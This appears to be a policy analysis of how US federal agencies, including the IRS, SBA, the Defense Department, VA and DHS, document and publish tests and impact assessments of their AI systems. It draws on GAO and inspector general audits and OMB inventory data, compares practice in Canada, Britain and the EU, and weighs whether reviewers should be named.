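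TIGTA's earlier report, *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), recommended that the IRS tighten its limits on employees' access to outside generative AI sites and set up its new AI governance structure faster. The IRS agreed to both recommendations in November 2024. About a year later, TIGTA's entry on the inspectors general's shared website still listed both as open.

In 2022 GAO recommended that the Defense Department establish a regular process for updating its AI strategy. In March 2024 the department issued guidance that called for a yearly review, and GAO decided that this met the intent of its recommendation. GAO made that decision before anyone could know whether the yearly reviews would continue.

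The department has made less progress on GAO's recommendation that it set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. It partly agreed, and in August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. In its October 2026 report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The suggestion has some weight because Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but Congress doesn't have to act on it.

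### The tax agency's missing test records

TIGTA issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Its auditors interviewed IRS program managers and data scientists and looked at how AI impact assessments documented checks on data quality. Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that one of five cases had documents describing the testing and the other four had none.

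Federal auditors usually build a finding from four elements. TIGTA's fits the pattern closely:

| Element | What the auditor has to establish | TIGTA's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What the agency should have done | Described the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose, as OMB requires |
| Condition | What it did | Kept testing documents for one case of five |
| Cause | Why it fell short | Managers "did not prioritize" documenting or standardizing the checks |
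| Effect | What the shortfall causes or could cause | Results that may be "inaccurate, biased, or unreliable" |

The auditors found that documents were missing, but they showed only that this may have led to wrong decisions for taxpayers, not that it did.

The four missing sets of documents also don't prove that four systems went untested. Managers in the IRS research unit told TIGTA that they had completed their data checks and had taken steps to see whether the data suited the purpose. The files would look the same whether or not they had, and a manager's memory is weak evidence, especially when she has a reason to remember doing the work. Even if the checks were done, nobody can repeat them when the tax code changes, or compare one model with another, without the documents. Because this finding is about data checks, it doesn't show how many of the five systems had a separate test of accuracy.

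The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures and to document whether its data are fit for use, and managers said they had already done so. TIGTA also recommended that the agency follow OMB's requirements for managing the risks of high-impact AI. The IRS said it would complete impact assessments for such systems already in use "as of November 2026," though OMB's deadline was April. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, likewise reported that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases.

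The IRS was running high-impact AI without finished assessments more than five months after the deadline. Vought tells agencies to stop using a noncompliant high-impact system unless they have a waiver, but Bracken mentions neither a waiver nor a shutdown. A lack of internal rules doesn't explain the unfinished assessments, since the IRS policy manual calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and for processes to measure their performance over time.

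### Tools missing from the tax agency's list

GAO's March audit of the IRS was broader. GAO examined the agency's AI inventories from 2022 to 2025, interviewed officials, and checked the June 2025 inventory for blank required fields and inconsistent dates. It also searched documents for AI tools missing from the inventory.

The IRS's internal inventory had 126 active AI uses, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS counted every use it had not retired as active, including 77 still in development. It had marked 65 of the 126 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, which left at most 61 for the public to see. The gap was similar in December 2024, when the IRS counted 107 uses internally and published 49.

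More than a quarter of the entries omitted how the use would benefit the agency, a basic omission because an impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the risks. Some entries were also late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on AI to detect possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. Another 43 uses had started before the first public inventory in August 2022 but did not appear on the internal list until 2023 or later. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing requirements and the time it took to explain the rules within the agency.

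GAO also found that the inventory omitted several AI tools that, according to IRS officials, the agency had obtained through contracts to help build criminal cases. These omissions are more serious than a blank field, because a tool that helps build a criminal case can severely affect a person, and officials who work from the inventory would not know to ask for its impact assessment. GAO found these tools through documents and interviews, so it may have missed others.

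GAO made eight recommendations, including quality checks on inventory entries and clearer internal instructions about what to report. It also told the IRS to identify the AI skills it lacked. The IRS's research unit alone had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. Losing specialists leaves fewer people to build models, test them, or explain old tests to auditors.

GAO studied how the IRS used AI, how good its inventory was and how it managed its investments. Those were reasonable subjects, and GAO did not need to run any model to study them. However, taxpayers cannot tell from the findings whether the IRS's software picks the right returns to examine.

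### An attempt to measure the tax agency's chat service

TIGTA came closer to measuring results in its June 2026 report on the IRS's chatbots and live chat, but the IRS's data were inadequate. Bramwell reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the IRS had not analyzed its chat applications and had no performance measures for them.

TIGTA counted 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024, of which the IRS had classified 290,181 (about 46 percent) as resolved, MeriTalk reported. But TIGTA warned that it could not determine a precise rate because the data were poor. The IRS had made errors in calculating key measures and often could not tell why a chat had ended, such as whether the taxpayer had given up in frustration, lost the connection, or been sent back to the telephone line.

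If 60,000 of the "unresolved" chats came from people who got their answer and closed the window, the true share of resolved chats would be 55 percent, even though the recorded share was below half. A survey could have helped estimate how many such chats there were, but the IRS had not offered one after live chats since September 2022.

The numbers also come from live chats, which normally involve an employee, so they are a poor guide to how well the automated chatbots answer questions. A separate count of wrong answers would be much more useful, but TIGTA could not produce one because the IRS did not keep the necessary records.

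### The small-business agency's unfinished rules

The SBA inspector general's September 2026 report, which includes the dispute over the fraud pilot, was a management advisory. Inspectors general use advisories to alert managers to problems quickly, often with less work than a full audit. The inspector general's staff compared SBA's progress with OMB's requirements and talked to managers.

Auditors credited the Small Business Administration (SBA) with "initial steps" but found that it lacked most of the structure for overseeing AI. The agency was piloting several AI models but had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no working process for identifying high-impact uses. It also had not convened its AI governance board.

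SBA managers and the inspector general read the same definition and reached opposite conclusions about fraud detection, partly because the agency had no established procedure for settling the question. The managers may have had good arguments, but without a written analysis, outsiders cannot judge them.

The six recommendations would fill most of these gaps. SBA should:

- finish the board's charter and bring the board together;
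- complete and publish its AI strategy and compliance plan;
- set up a process for updating its policies on technology, data, privacy and cybersecurity;
- write a generative AI policy with safeguards;
- collect all AI uses across the agency and update the inventory at least once a year;
- get better at identifying high-impact uses.

The inspector general recorded all six as resolved but will not close any of them until SBA supplies evidence, FedScoop reported. Douglas Robertson, SBA's deputy chief information officer, acknowledged that the agency had not met every OMB requirement and said it was "actively working" on governance and risk management.

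If SBA carried out every recommendation, it would have a board, a strategy and a better list. These changes would not show how many honest borrowers the fraud software flags, but they would make it much harder for a manager to decide privately that the agency didn't need to find out.

### Ten military systems

The Defense Department has its own "Responsible AI" policy, based on ethical principles it adopted in 2020 and six tenets from 2021. GAO used that policy as its main standard, so its results do not measure compliance with M-25-21.

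GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department, including the military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. Each answered questions about one AI use. The examples ranged from software that recognizes targets to AI agents. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which reported these answers:

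| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's tenets? | Four respondents said none did |
| Will the department continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

The four uses without matching requirements are a bad sign but not necessarily evidence of danger, since a team might have built sensible limits into a system without writing them as formal requirements. The three uncertain answers are more worrying than they first appear. Someone else may have planned the monitoring, but if the office responsible for a system doesn't know whether anyone will watch its outputs, it is poorly placed to notice when the monitoring stops.

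GAO also found some progress. All 10 had done something to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward oversight activities. Some faced practical obstacles. Bot Mutiny noted, for example, that the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment.

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the central office that should help them, was short of staff. It was authorized to have 10 Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the same figure. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the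 department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during that time they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The council had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

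In August 2025 the department also moved the central office lower in the hierarchy, placing its chief, who had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. GAO describes a Responsible AI division whose task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. Careful testing can support adoption by making soldiers more willing to use a good system, but the two goals conflict when a test shows that a system should be delayed, particularly under a 2026 strategy that calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing.

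GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. Neither one directly calls for adding requirements to the four systems or arranging monitoring for the other three. It is also unclear what the agreement on staffing means, because officials had just told GAO that they did not expect to hire.

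### What ten systems can say about hundreds

The samples don't justify concluding that 40 percent of military AI lacks requirements that match the department's tenets, or that 80 percent of high-impact AI at the IRS has no testing documents.

Part of the problem is size. Suppose auditors had drawn their cases at random from a large group of systems. Statisticians can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true share in at least 95 of 100 such samples. For small samples the ranges are very wide:

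| Result in a random sample | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| 40 of 100 | 30% to 50% |

Even these ranges don't apply when the cases are chosen deliberately. The Defense Department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. If the 10 surveyed uses are among them, GAO's survey doesn't show whether the other 368 have matching requirements. The number without them could be anywhere from 4 to 372, or 1 to 98 percent of the total. GAO warned against generalizing from its sample. The total of 378 is also probably too low, as officials told GAO.

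It is also unclear how the selection biased the results. If each office offered the system it was proudest of, the rest are probably worse. If the auditors concentrated on the most dangerous systems, the rest might have weaker documentation because nobody worried about them, or might need little documentation. The sample also weighted each part of the department equally, so an office with three AI uses counted as much as one with 100.

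If TIGTA's five cases were all of the IRS's high-impact systems, then 20 percent is the exact share for that agency on that date and needs no interval. Bracken does not report how the auditors chose them. Either way, the result does not extend to the Department of Labor or the Department of Veterans Affairs.

A small sample can disprove a claim about every case. If the IRS said that it documented the testing of all its high-impact AI, TIGTA's four cases would refute it. Small samples also let auditors ask why something went wrong. Managers said they had done the checks but hadn't thought it worth writing them down, which a questionnaire sent to every agency would be unlikely to reveal.

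Auditors can cover the whole government when they ask simpler questions. In a December 2023 report, GAO reviewed AI at 23 agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. GAO made 35 recommendations and noted that agencies still lacked government-wide guidance on acquiring and using AI. This kind of audit reliably shows whether agencies have lists and policies, but it does not involve testing each use.

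### What an audit of accuracy would take

Auditors could measure accuracy themselves. In the rent agency example, software picks 1,000 households a month for officers to check. The agency says 12 percent of these households turn out to be hiding income, compared with 4 percent of households picked at random.

An inspector general could pick 300 of the 12,000 cases at random and have experienced officers investigate them again without seeing the first results. If 36 were hiding income, the estimate would be 12 percent, with a range of roughly 8 to 16 percent. That would be good evidence that the software beats random selection, but not enough to show whether the agency's 12 percent was slightly exaggerated.

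Finding out what the software misses is harder, because the auditors would have to investigate households it never picked. Another 300 random checks might find 12 with hidden income, or 4 percent, with a range of about 2 to 7 percent. Across nearly 400,000 households, that range means about 8,000 to 28,000 missed cases.

Together these two samples require 600 investigations, more than half the number the agency's officers complete in a month. The auditors would also need to borrow those officers or hire people who know the rent rules equally well. An inspector general who oversees dozens of other programs may reasonably prefer to ask for the agency's own test results.

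TIGTA's finding about missing documents therefore matters even though it contains no error rate. If the rent agency had kept checking 100 randomly chosen households a month, as its assessment could have promised, it would have 1,200 results after a year. If 48 of those showed hidden income, the auditors could estimate the overall rate at between 3 and 5 percent without visiting any families. They could then re-check a few dozen files to see whether the officers had recorded the results honestly.

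## What agencies publish about test and assessment results

An auditor can ask the rent agency for the results of its random checks. A tenant whose payments are at stake can see only what the agency publishes, which may be a single word. An agency can disclose a test or an assessment in four degrees of detail:

| What the agency publishes | The rent agency's version | What a tenant could learn |
|---|---|---|
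| Confirmation | "Pre-deployment testing: yes" | Somebody ran a test of some kind |
| Summary of the result | "Of the 1,000 households the software picked, 120 hid income. Honest households with seasonal work were three times as likely as others to face a check." | How often the software is wrong, and about whom |
| Full report | The method, date, software version, results for each group and reviewer's comments | Whether the test was good enough to support the summary |
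| Underlying data | Each household's score and what the officer found, without names | Whether the agency's arithmetic is right, and what it failed to look for |

A published number does not always summarize the result. If the rent agency announced that its software was "97 percent accurate," the tenant would learn almost nothing, because hidden income is so rare that software that flagged nobody would be 96 percent accurate. A 200-page report with the error rates blacked out would tell her less than two honest sentences, and a spreadsheet of anonymous scores might help a statistician but not the tenant.

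Federal rules mostly get agencies to publish confirmations.

### Nine questions about risk

The main public record is the use case inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to submit their entries by December 22, 2025, and to post a public version by January 28, 2026. Agencies had to include pilots, recently retired systems and uses still in development. They could report routine office uses, such as scheduling meetings or drafting documents, as a group unless the use was high-impact.

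An ordinary entry covers the problem the AI should solve, its expected benefits, its outputs, its vendor and the data used to train or evaluate it. For a high-impact use that is fully deployed, the agency must also answer nine questions about risk. The table lists these questions with counts of the agencies' answers. The counts come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register built from OMB's combined file for all agencies, and cover all 445 high-impact uses, including those that are not deployed.

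| Question | Done or in place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agency tested the system before deployment? | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Has it completed an AI impact assessment? | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| What are the potential impacts, and how did the agency identify them? | Free text, not counted | | | |
| Has anyone conducted an independent review? | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
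| Is there a process for ongoing monitoring? | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Do operators get sufficient training? | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Is there an appropriate fail-safe? | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Is there an appeal process? | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| How has the agency consulted users and the public? | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

None of the nine questions asks for a test score, a test date or a reviewer's name. Seven are multiple choice, and the question about consultation has a list of options to tick. An agency could describe its test results in the free-text answer on potential impacts, but OMB doesn't ask it to. The only date in the entry is the date the system went into operation or the pilot began.

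An agency can truthfully answer yes to the monitoring question if it has a process for monitoring, even if nobody has used it yet.

The entry also has space for links to a privacy impact assessment, the system's source code and any training or test data that the agency must publish as open data. It has no space for a link to the AI impact assessment or the test report. Under M-25-21, OMB requires agencies to release custom-built AI code as open source where practicable, with exceptions for legal restrictions, contracts, security and risks to the agency's operations. A programmer might therefore be able to read a federal AI tool's code without finding out how often the tool was wrong in the agency's own test.

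OMB allows agencies to publish their full impact assessments, except for details that the law protects. But the instructions give them no reason to, and the official filling in the form only has to select "yes" from a menu.

### What agencies may withhold

Agencies may leave a use out of the public inventory if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. The main test is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records but exempts, among other things, classified material, trade secrets and some law enforcement information. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB doesn't accept a lack of interaction with the public, a wish to avoid embarrassment, or "a desire to conceal inefficiency, violations of law, or administrative error" as reasons to withhold a use.

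These are good rules, but outsiders can't easily check whether agencies follow them. AI Analytics found 24 entries in OMB's file that agencies had marked as withheld, including 15 from NASA and three from the Environmental Protection Agency. That count can't include uses that agencies removed without leaving an entry. When GAO audited the IRS, the agency had kept about half of its active uses off the public list.

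Members of the public can still use the Freedom of Information Act to request a test report or impact assessment, but they have to know that the document exists. They can learn this from a "yes" in the inventory. The agency may withhold the parts that an exemption covers.

Agencies must also publish summaries of their waivers and determinations. The waiver summaries were due by April 3, 2026. If a use is secret, the agency must still publish how many of its uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each, though these counts don't reveal what the systems do.

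OMB's reporting instructions are weaker on determinations because they set no deadline for publishing them and include no separate field for the reason. Agencies can just choose a label from a preset list, as they did for the 110 uses they ruled out in 2025.

Few waivers have appeared so far. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department wrote that its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review and told OMB. But it also classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool needed neither a review nor a waiver. The entry could reflect a clerical mistake or unusual caution.

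Waivers may matter more at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its new AI policy lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). OMB's publication requirement for agencies covers only waivers of the minimum practices in M-25-21, so DHS would not have to tell the public under OMB's instructions if it waived one of its own prohibitions.

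### Reading the 2025 figures

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 are high-impact. Agencies reported that independent reviews were finished for 37 of the 445 (8 percent) and in progress for 90. They did not give a review status for the other 318.

Agencies probably didn't have to answer for many of the 318 risky systems they left blank. The nine questions are compulsory only for fully deployed uses, so an agency may skip them for a system that it is still building, is running as a pilot or has retired. AI Analytics rightly counts a blank as "not stated" rather than "no," but its introduction treats all the safeguards as required for all 445 uses. The introduction also attributes the blanks to "seven in ten agencies," although the figures count uses, not agencies.

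The number needed here is how many of the 445 are deployed. AI Analytics gives stages only for the inventory as a whole:

| Stage | Uses |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage given | 338 |
| **Total** | **3,611** |

If all 37 finished independent reviews were of deployed uses, agencies had finished the review for roughly 12 to 29 percent of their deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, and FedScoop found in April that 90 of the VA's were deployed. The VA's other 125 or so did not need answers, which leaves at most about 320 deployed uses across the government, and 37 of 320 is 12 percent. The 29 percent figure is 37 of 127, and it assumes that the only deployed uses are the 127 for which agencies gave an answer about independent review.

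Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85 percent lacked at least some of the required risk information. Brookings counted "in progress" as lacking, which is reasonable for a system that already affects people's lives. Its measure is also stricter than the one for independent review, because a use with eight good answers and one missing answer counts toward the 85 percent.

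Both figures describe the inventory in the spring. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that OMB last updated its inventory file on April 14. If OMB has not updated it since, AI Analytics' August count leaves out the answers that DHS added in the summer.

News reports also differ on how fast the inventory grew. GovExec put the increase at 105 percent, from 1,757 uses in 2024, and ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* repeated that the total had more than doubled. Brookings put it at 69 percent. The figures differ because agencies added more uses to the 2024 inventory after the CIO Council announced an early count of "more than 1,700" from 37 agencies in January 2025. Brookings reports that 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses made up 16.5 percent of the final 2024 inventory, which implies a total of about 2,130.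 Growth from that total is about 70 percent, so the lower figure is correct.

Brookings and AI Analytics count 41 agencies with reported uses, while GovExec refers to 56 "submitting agencies." GovExec doesn't explain its figure, which may include agencies that told OMB they had no uses to report individually.

Reported safeguards changed much more between 2024 and 2025. In December 2024, according to the CIO Council, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of their rights- or safety-impacting uses, and nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal the result or opt out of the AI. In the 2025 file, agencies reported finished impact assessments for 8 percent of high-impact uses and an established appeal process for 4 percent. A drop this large can't be due to lost assessments alone. The categories changed, and the 2025 percentages include many systems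 that did not need an answer. But outsiders can't tell from OMB's 2025 file whether the safeguards reported in 2024 are still in place.

Even a filled-in entry may not make clear what a system does. Brookings found that two Justice Department offices had apparently listed the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. Neither gave details about managing its risks, although the tool has helped determine who is eligible for early release. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* that it was extremely hard to tell from the department's inventory how good the AI was or who was "conducting the oversight or auditing or stress testing."

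### Veterans Affairs: less detail than the year before

The VA uses AI in medical care. A patient might reasonably want test results showing how many growths a colonoscopy tool misses, or how often software that helps read breast exams raises a false alarm.

In its 2024 entries, the VA described how it managed risk and what it was doing to protect veterans from inappropriate uses. Its 2025 entries in OMB's file were less detailed, Friedler told FedScoop. She acknowledged that the VA might be taking as much care as before and simply publishing less, but said the missing information gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was still taking that care.

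The VA's confirmations were more complete than those of several other agencies. Around the April deadline, it posted an updated inventory on its website with all nine risk questions answered for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including the colonoscopy and breast-exam tools. The General Services Administration's inventory, by contrast, did not sort uses by risk at all, according to FedScoop.

The VA's two inventories show why completeness is an inadequate measure of disclosure. An agency can answer every question and still publish less than it did a year earlier if it replaces explanations with menu choices. One paragraph about how the VA tested the colonoscopy tool would be more useful to a veteran than nine confirmations.

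### Homeland Security: a face recognition app

In 2023 GAO recommended that DHS include all the required information in its AI inventory, and in March 2024 GAO found that gaps remained. GAO also found that DHS did not check whether the entries were really AI, and concluded that one of two cybersecurity uses in the inventory was not.

The department's inventory for 2024 described 158 active uses, up from 67 in the previous one, an improvement that Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called a significant achievement. But according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the department's inspector general reported in February 2025 that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including a face recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The uses were on the department's internal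 list, but it had not formally justified leaving them out.

Mobile Fortify, a phone app, became the best-known entry in the next inventory. Immigration agents use it to identify people by photographing their faces or capturing their fingerprints, which the app compares with government records. ICE began using it in May 2025. In January 2026 DHS listed it as high-impact and deployed, but FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that ICE still had not finished the impact assessment, identified the potential impacts or completed its monitoring protocols, and had no established fail-safe or appeal process.

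The disclosure was fairly informative because it showed the public that agents were using the app on people before ICE had worked out what harm it might do. ICE was not yet in breach of OMB's deadline, which was more than two months away.

By an update dated June 12, the monitoring entry had changed to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." DHS gave no monitoring results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE also wrote that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, runs them.

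ICE's statement that it does not test the models is the most useful thing in the entry, and it raises an obvious question. CBP may well have tested them, but good results on photographs from an airport counter would not show how the app performs on a hurried picture taken in the street. ICE could test the app as its agents use it without owning the models. A short summary would need to include only a few facts:

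- how many phone photographs ICE tested, and when;
- how often the app named the wrong person;
- how often it failed to find someone who was on file;
- what agents did when the app and a person's documents disagreed.

None of these would reveal how the matching software works.

GAO checked the DHS inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information. Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford (2026) were much more critical in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published in October in *Just Security*, an online journal on law and security. Their summary said that DHS and ICE had failed to meet "even the minimal transparency standards" set by the Trump administration. They argued that the public could not assess the risks and effects of particular systems from what DHS had published.

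The two findings mostly address different questions. GAO checked whether information was present in January's filing, so an entry of "in progress" would count. It did not examine whether Mobile Fortify identifies people correctly. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether a reader could judge the systems, and a reader plainly cannot judge Mobile Fortify. GAO's finding is therefore good evidence that DHS filled in its form, but it does little to show that the public knows enough about the app.

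DHS publishes even less about systems that it decides are not high-impact. It presumed that ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants, was high-impact, then determined that it was not. DHS's published reason, which FedScoop quoted, was that the tool's outputs are only addresses and are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. DHS gave no reason when it made the same change to a CBP tool for checking travelers' identities on mobile devices, and it erased the risk answers that CBP had previously filled in, according to FedScoop. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that after such a downgrade "the file gets thinner," just when the public most needs an explanation.

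Bowman praised one entry in the same update, in which ICE disclosed the vendor, risks and safeguards of a translation tool used in immigration interviews. But the tool had already been operating for about a year, and the previous version of the inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

### Publication rules in Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canada's Treasury Board directive on automated decisions requires a department to post the final results of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into production. Where the directive requires a peer review, the department must also publish the review or a plain-language summary of its findings. The public can therefore look up the score and impact level of the Canadian system that helps manage employment insurance files and read the department's answers, whereas for US systems the public can learn only whether a comparable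 assessment exists.

The directive binds departments as government policy, not statute, and does not cover every automated tool. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, released a register of 303 automated tools in the Canadian government. At the time, departments had published only about 20 assessments. The gap shows that a strong duty to publish can leave most of a government's tools without a published assessment. It does not show how many departments broke the rule, because some of the tools were too old or too minor to need an assessment.

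Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which departments fill in for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The form has fields for the model's performance, the risks and any impact assessments carried out, so an official who completes it conscientiously would publish a summary of the results. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, again through policy rather than statute. Early compliance was poor, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

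The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a public authority that uses a high-risk system to register that use in an EU database. The entry must include summaries of the authority's assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and, where one is required, its data protection assessment. The authority does not have to publish the full assessments. Police, border and immigration authorities register in a section closed to the public and don't have to include the summaries. A European equivalent of Mobile Fortify would therefore have no public entry, so the American inventory is more open on this point.

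These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. It also proposed that companies no longer have to register systems in high-risk fields that they had judged not to be high-risk. Registering such a system is roughly the European equivalent of publishing a determination. The database is too new to provide useful evidence about whether authorities comply.

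Canada offers the best model for OMB because its departments must publish an assessment's findings as well as the fact that it took place. The British experience suggests that OMB would have to keep pressing agencies for the results.

### Arguments against publishing more

The most serious objection to publishing test results is security, but it applies mainly to full reports and underlying data. If DHS published a full test report on software that examines luggage scans, a smuggler could look up which kind of object it misses most often. A report on fraud-detection software could help a thief in the same way. A smuggler would gain little from learning only that the software misses, say, 6 percent of banned objects overall. OMB already tells agencies to remove the sensitive details and publish the rest.

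Vendors may object that test results reveal their secrets, and a full report might describe a model's design or training data, which a competitor could use. An error rate measured on the agency's own cases reveals very little about either, though it may embarrass the vendor. NIST has published error rates for named face recognition products for years, and companies keep submitting their software and advertising the good results. An agency should still settle in the contract what it can publish, because a vendor that has been promised confidentiality will have a better case for withholding results later.

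People could also use published details to fool a system. Suppose the rent agency revealed that irregular bank deposits raise a household's score. Someone hiding income could ask an employer to pay the same amount every week. To prevent this, the agency can keep the details of the scoring private and check some households at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check. It can still publish how often the software is wrong.

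Agencies might also learn to game the numbers. The rent agency's software finds 120 cases among its 1,000 highest scorers, a success rate of 12 percent. If 80 of those cases are among the top 500, the agency could check only those 500 and advertise a 16 percent success rate while finding 40 fewer cases a month. A summary should therefore give the success rate, the number of cases found and an estimate of the number missed.

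Publication could make reviews less honest, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A reviewer who expects her comments to be published may soften them, or raise her real concerns by telephone and leave nothing in the file. The official who reads the assessment would then have worse information. To reduce this risk, the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold some of the advice that officials receive before making a decision.

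But secrecy can also make reviewers timid. A reviewer who reports a serious problem only to her boss risks annoying him, and gains nothing if he ignores her. He has a reason to deal with her main concerns if the agency must publish them with its response. Federal experience doesn't show which effect is stronger, because agencies don't normally publish these reviews. Canada's option of publishing either a full peer review or a summary is a sensible compromise. With a summary, the reviewer can write frankly for the official and the public still learns what she found, provided that she approves the summary.

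Publication also takes staff time, and small agencies have few people who can explain an error rate. But for a deployed high-impact system, the agency should already have the results in its impact assessment. Copying out the test date, software version, number of cases, both error rates, the largest gap between groups and the reviewer's main concern might take an afternoon. If it takes longer, there is probably a problem with the assessment.

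OMB could add those items to the inventory for every deployed high-impact use and leave full reports to case-by-case decisions. But agencies would then be more tempted to determine that a system is not high-impact, since that would spare them from publishing its error rates. OMB would need to require a written reason for each determination and keep earlier answers visible. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, which otherwise praises the Treasury Department's inventory, suggests a public edit history for purposes like this. With an edit history, CBP could still have downgraded its traveler identity tool, but anyone could have read its earlier answers.

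## Should the assessors be named?

If OMB persuaded every agency to publish its reviewers' main concerns, a tenant at the rent agency could read that the test covered too few seasonal workers. But she would not know who raised the concern, or whether that person was qualified to spot other problems.

Outside auditors already put their names to their work. A GAO report names the official in charge and the main staff who contributed, and a senior official normally signs an inspector general's report. Vought doesn't require an agency to publish the name of its independent reviewer or of the official who accepts the risk, and the inventory has no field for either. OMB also lets agencies replace the contact email for each use with a general inquiries address in the public version.

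### The argument for publishing names

The case for naming assessors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can rely on an assessment only if they can judge whether the assessor was competent and independent.
2. They can't judge that without knowing who she is.
3. Agencies can keep the harms of naming her within reasonable limits.
4. Agencies should therefore publish her name.

One objection to naming reviewers is that an inspector general could check them instead. Airline passengers don't know who inspected the engines, but they assume that somebody with access to the records checks the inspectors. An inspector general could also see things that a tenant can't, such as a reviewer's performance appraisals and her full comments. But inspectors general examine few systems, so nobody would check most reviewers. Publishing a name also reaches people whom an inspector general would not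 think to ask. A former colleague may know that the reviewer helped choose the software, and a rival vendor may know that she has applied for a job at the winning company.

Readers also have less need to trust the assessor when they can check her work. If the rent agency published its test data, a statistician could recalculate the error rates without knowing who ran the test. Names therefore matter most when the public can't check the work, as is usual for federal AI. But a name beside "Independent review: yes" would be nearly useless, because the tenant still wouldn't know what the assessor found. An agency that has time to publish only the name or the findings should publish the findings.

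Readers also probably don't need a name to judge an assessor. The rent agency could describe its reviewer as a statistician with eight years' experience of testing fraud models, who reports to the deputy head, took no part in choosing the software and owns no shares in the vendor. The tenant would learn more from that than from an unfamiliar name. But the agency writes the description, and outsiders can't easily check it or notice what it omits. An agency that asks only about shares, for example, won't find out that the reviewer is married to the head of the fraud office.

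Naming reviewers does let readers link each person's reviews into a track record. Suppose a good reviewer overlooks a serious flaw in 10 percent of her reviews, a poor one does so in 30 percent, and every such flaw eventually becomes public. A reader who initially thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be good or poor should put the chance that she is good at 56 percent after one review with no overlooked serious flaw, and at 78 percent after five. But agencies reported only 37 finished independent reviews for high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, so at most seven people could have done five each.

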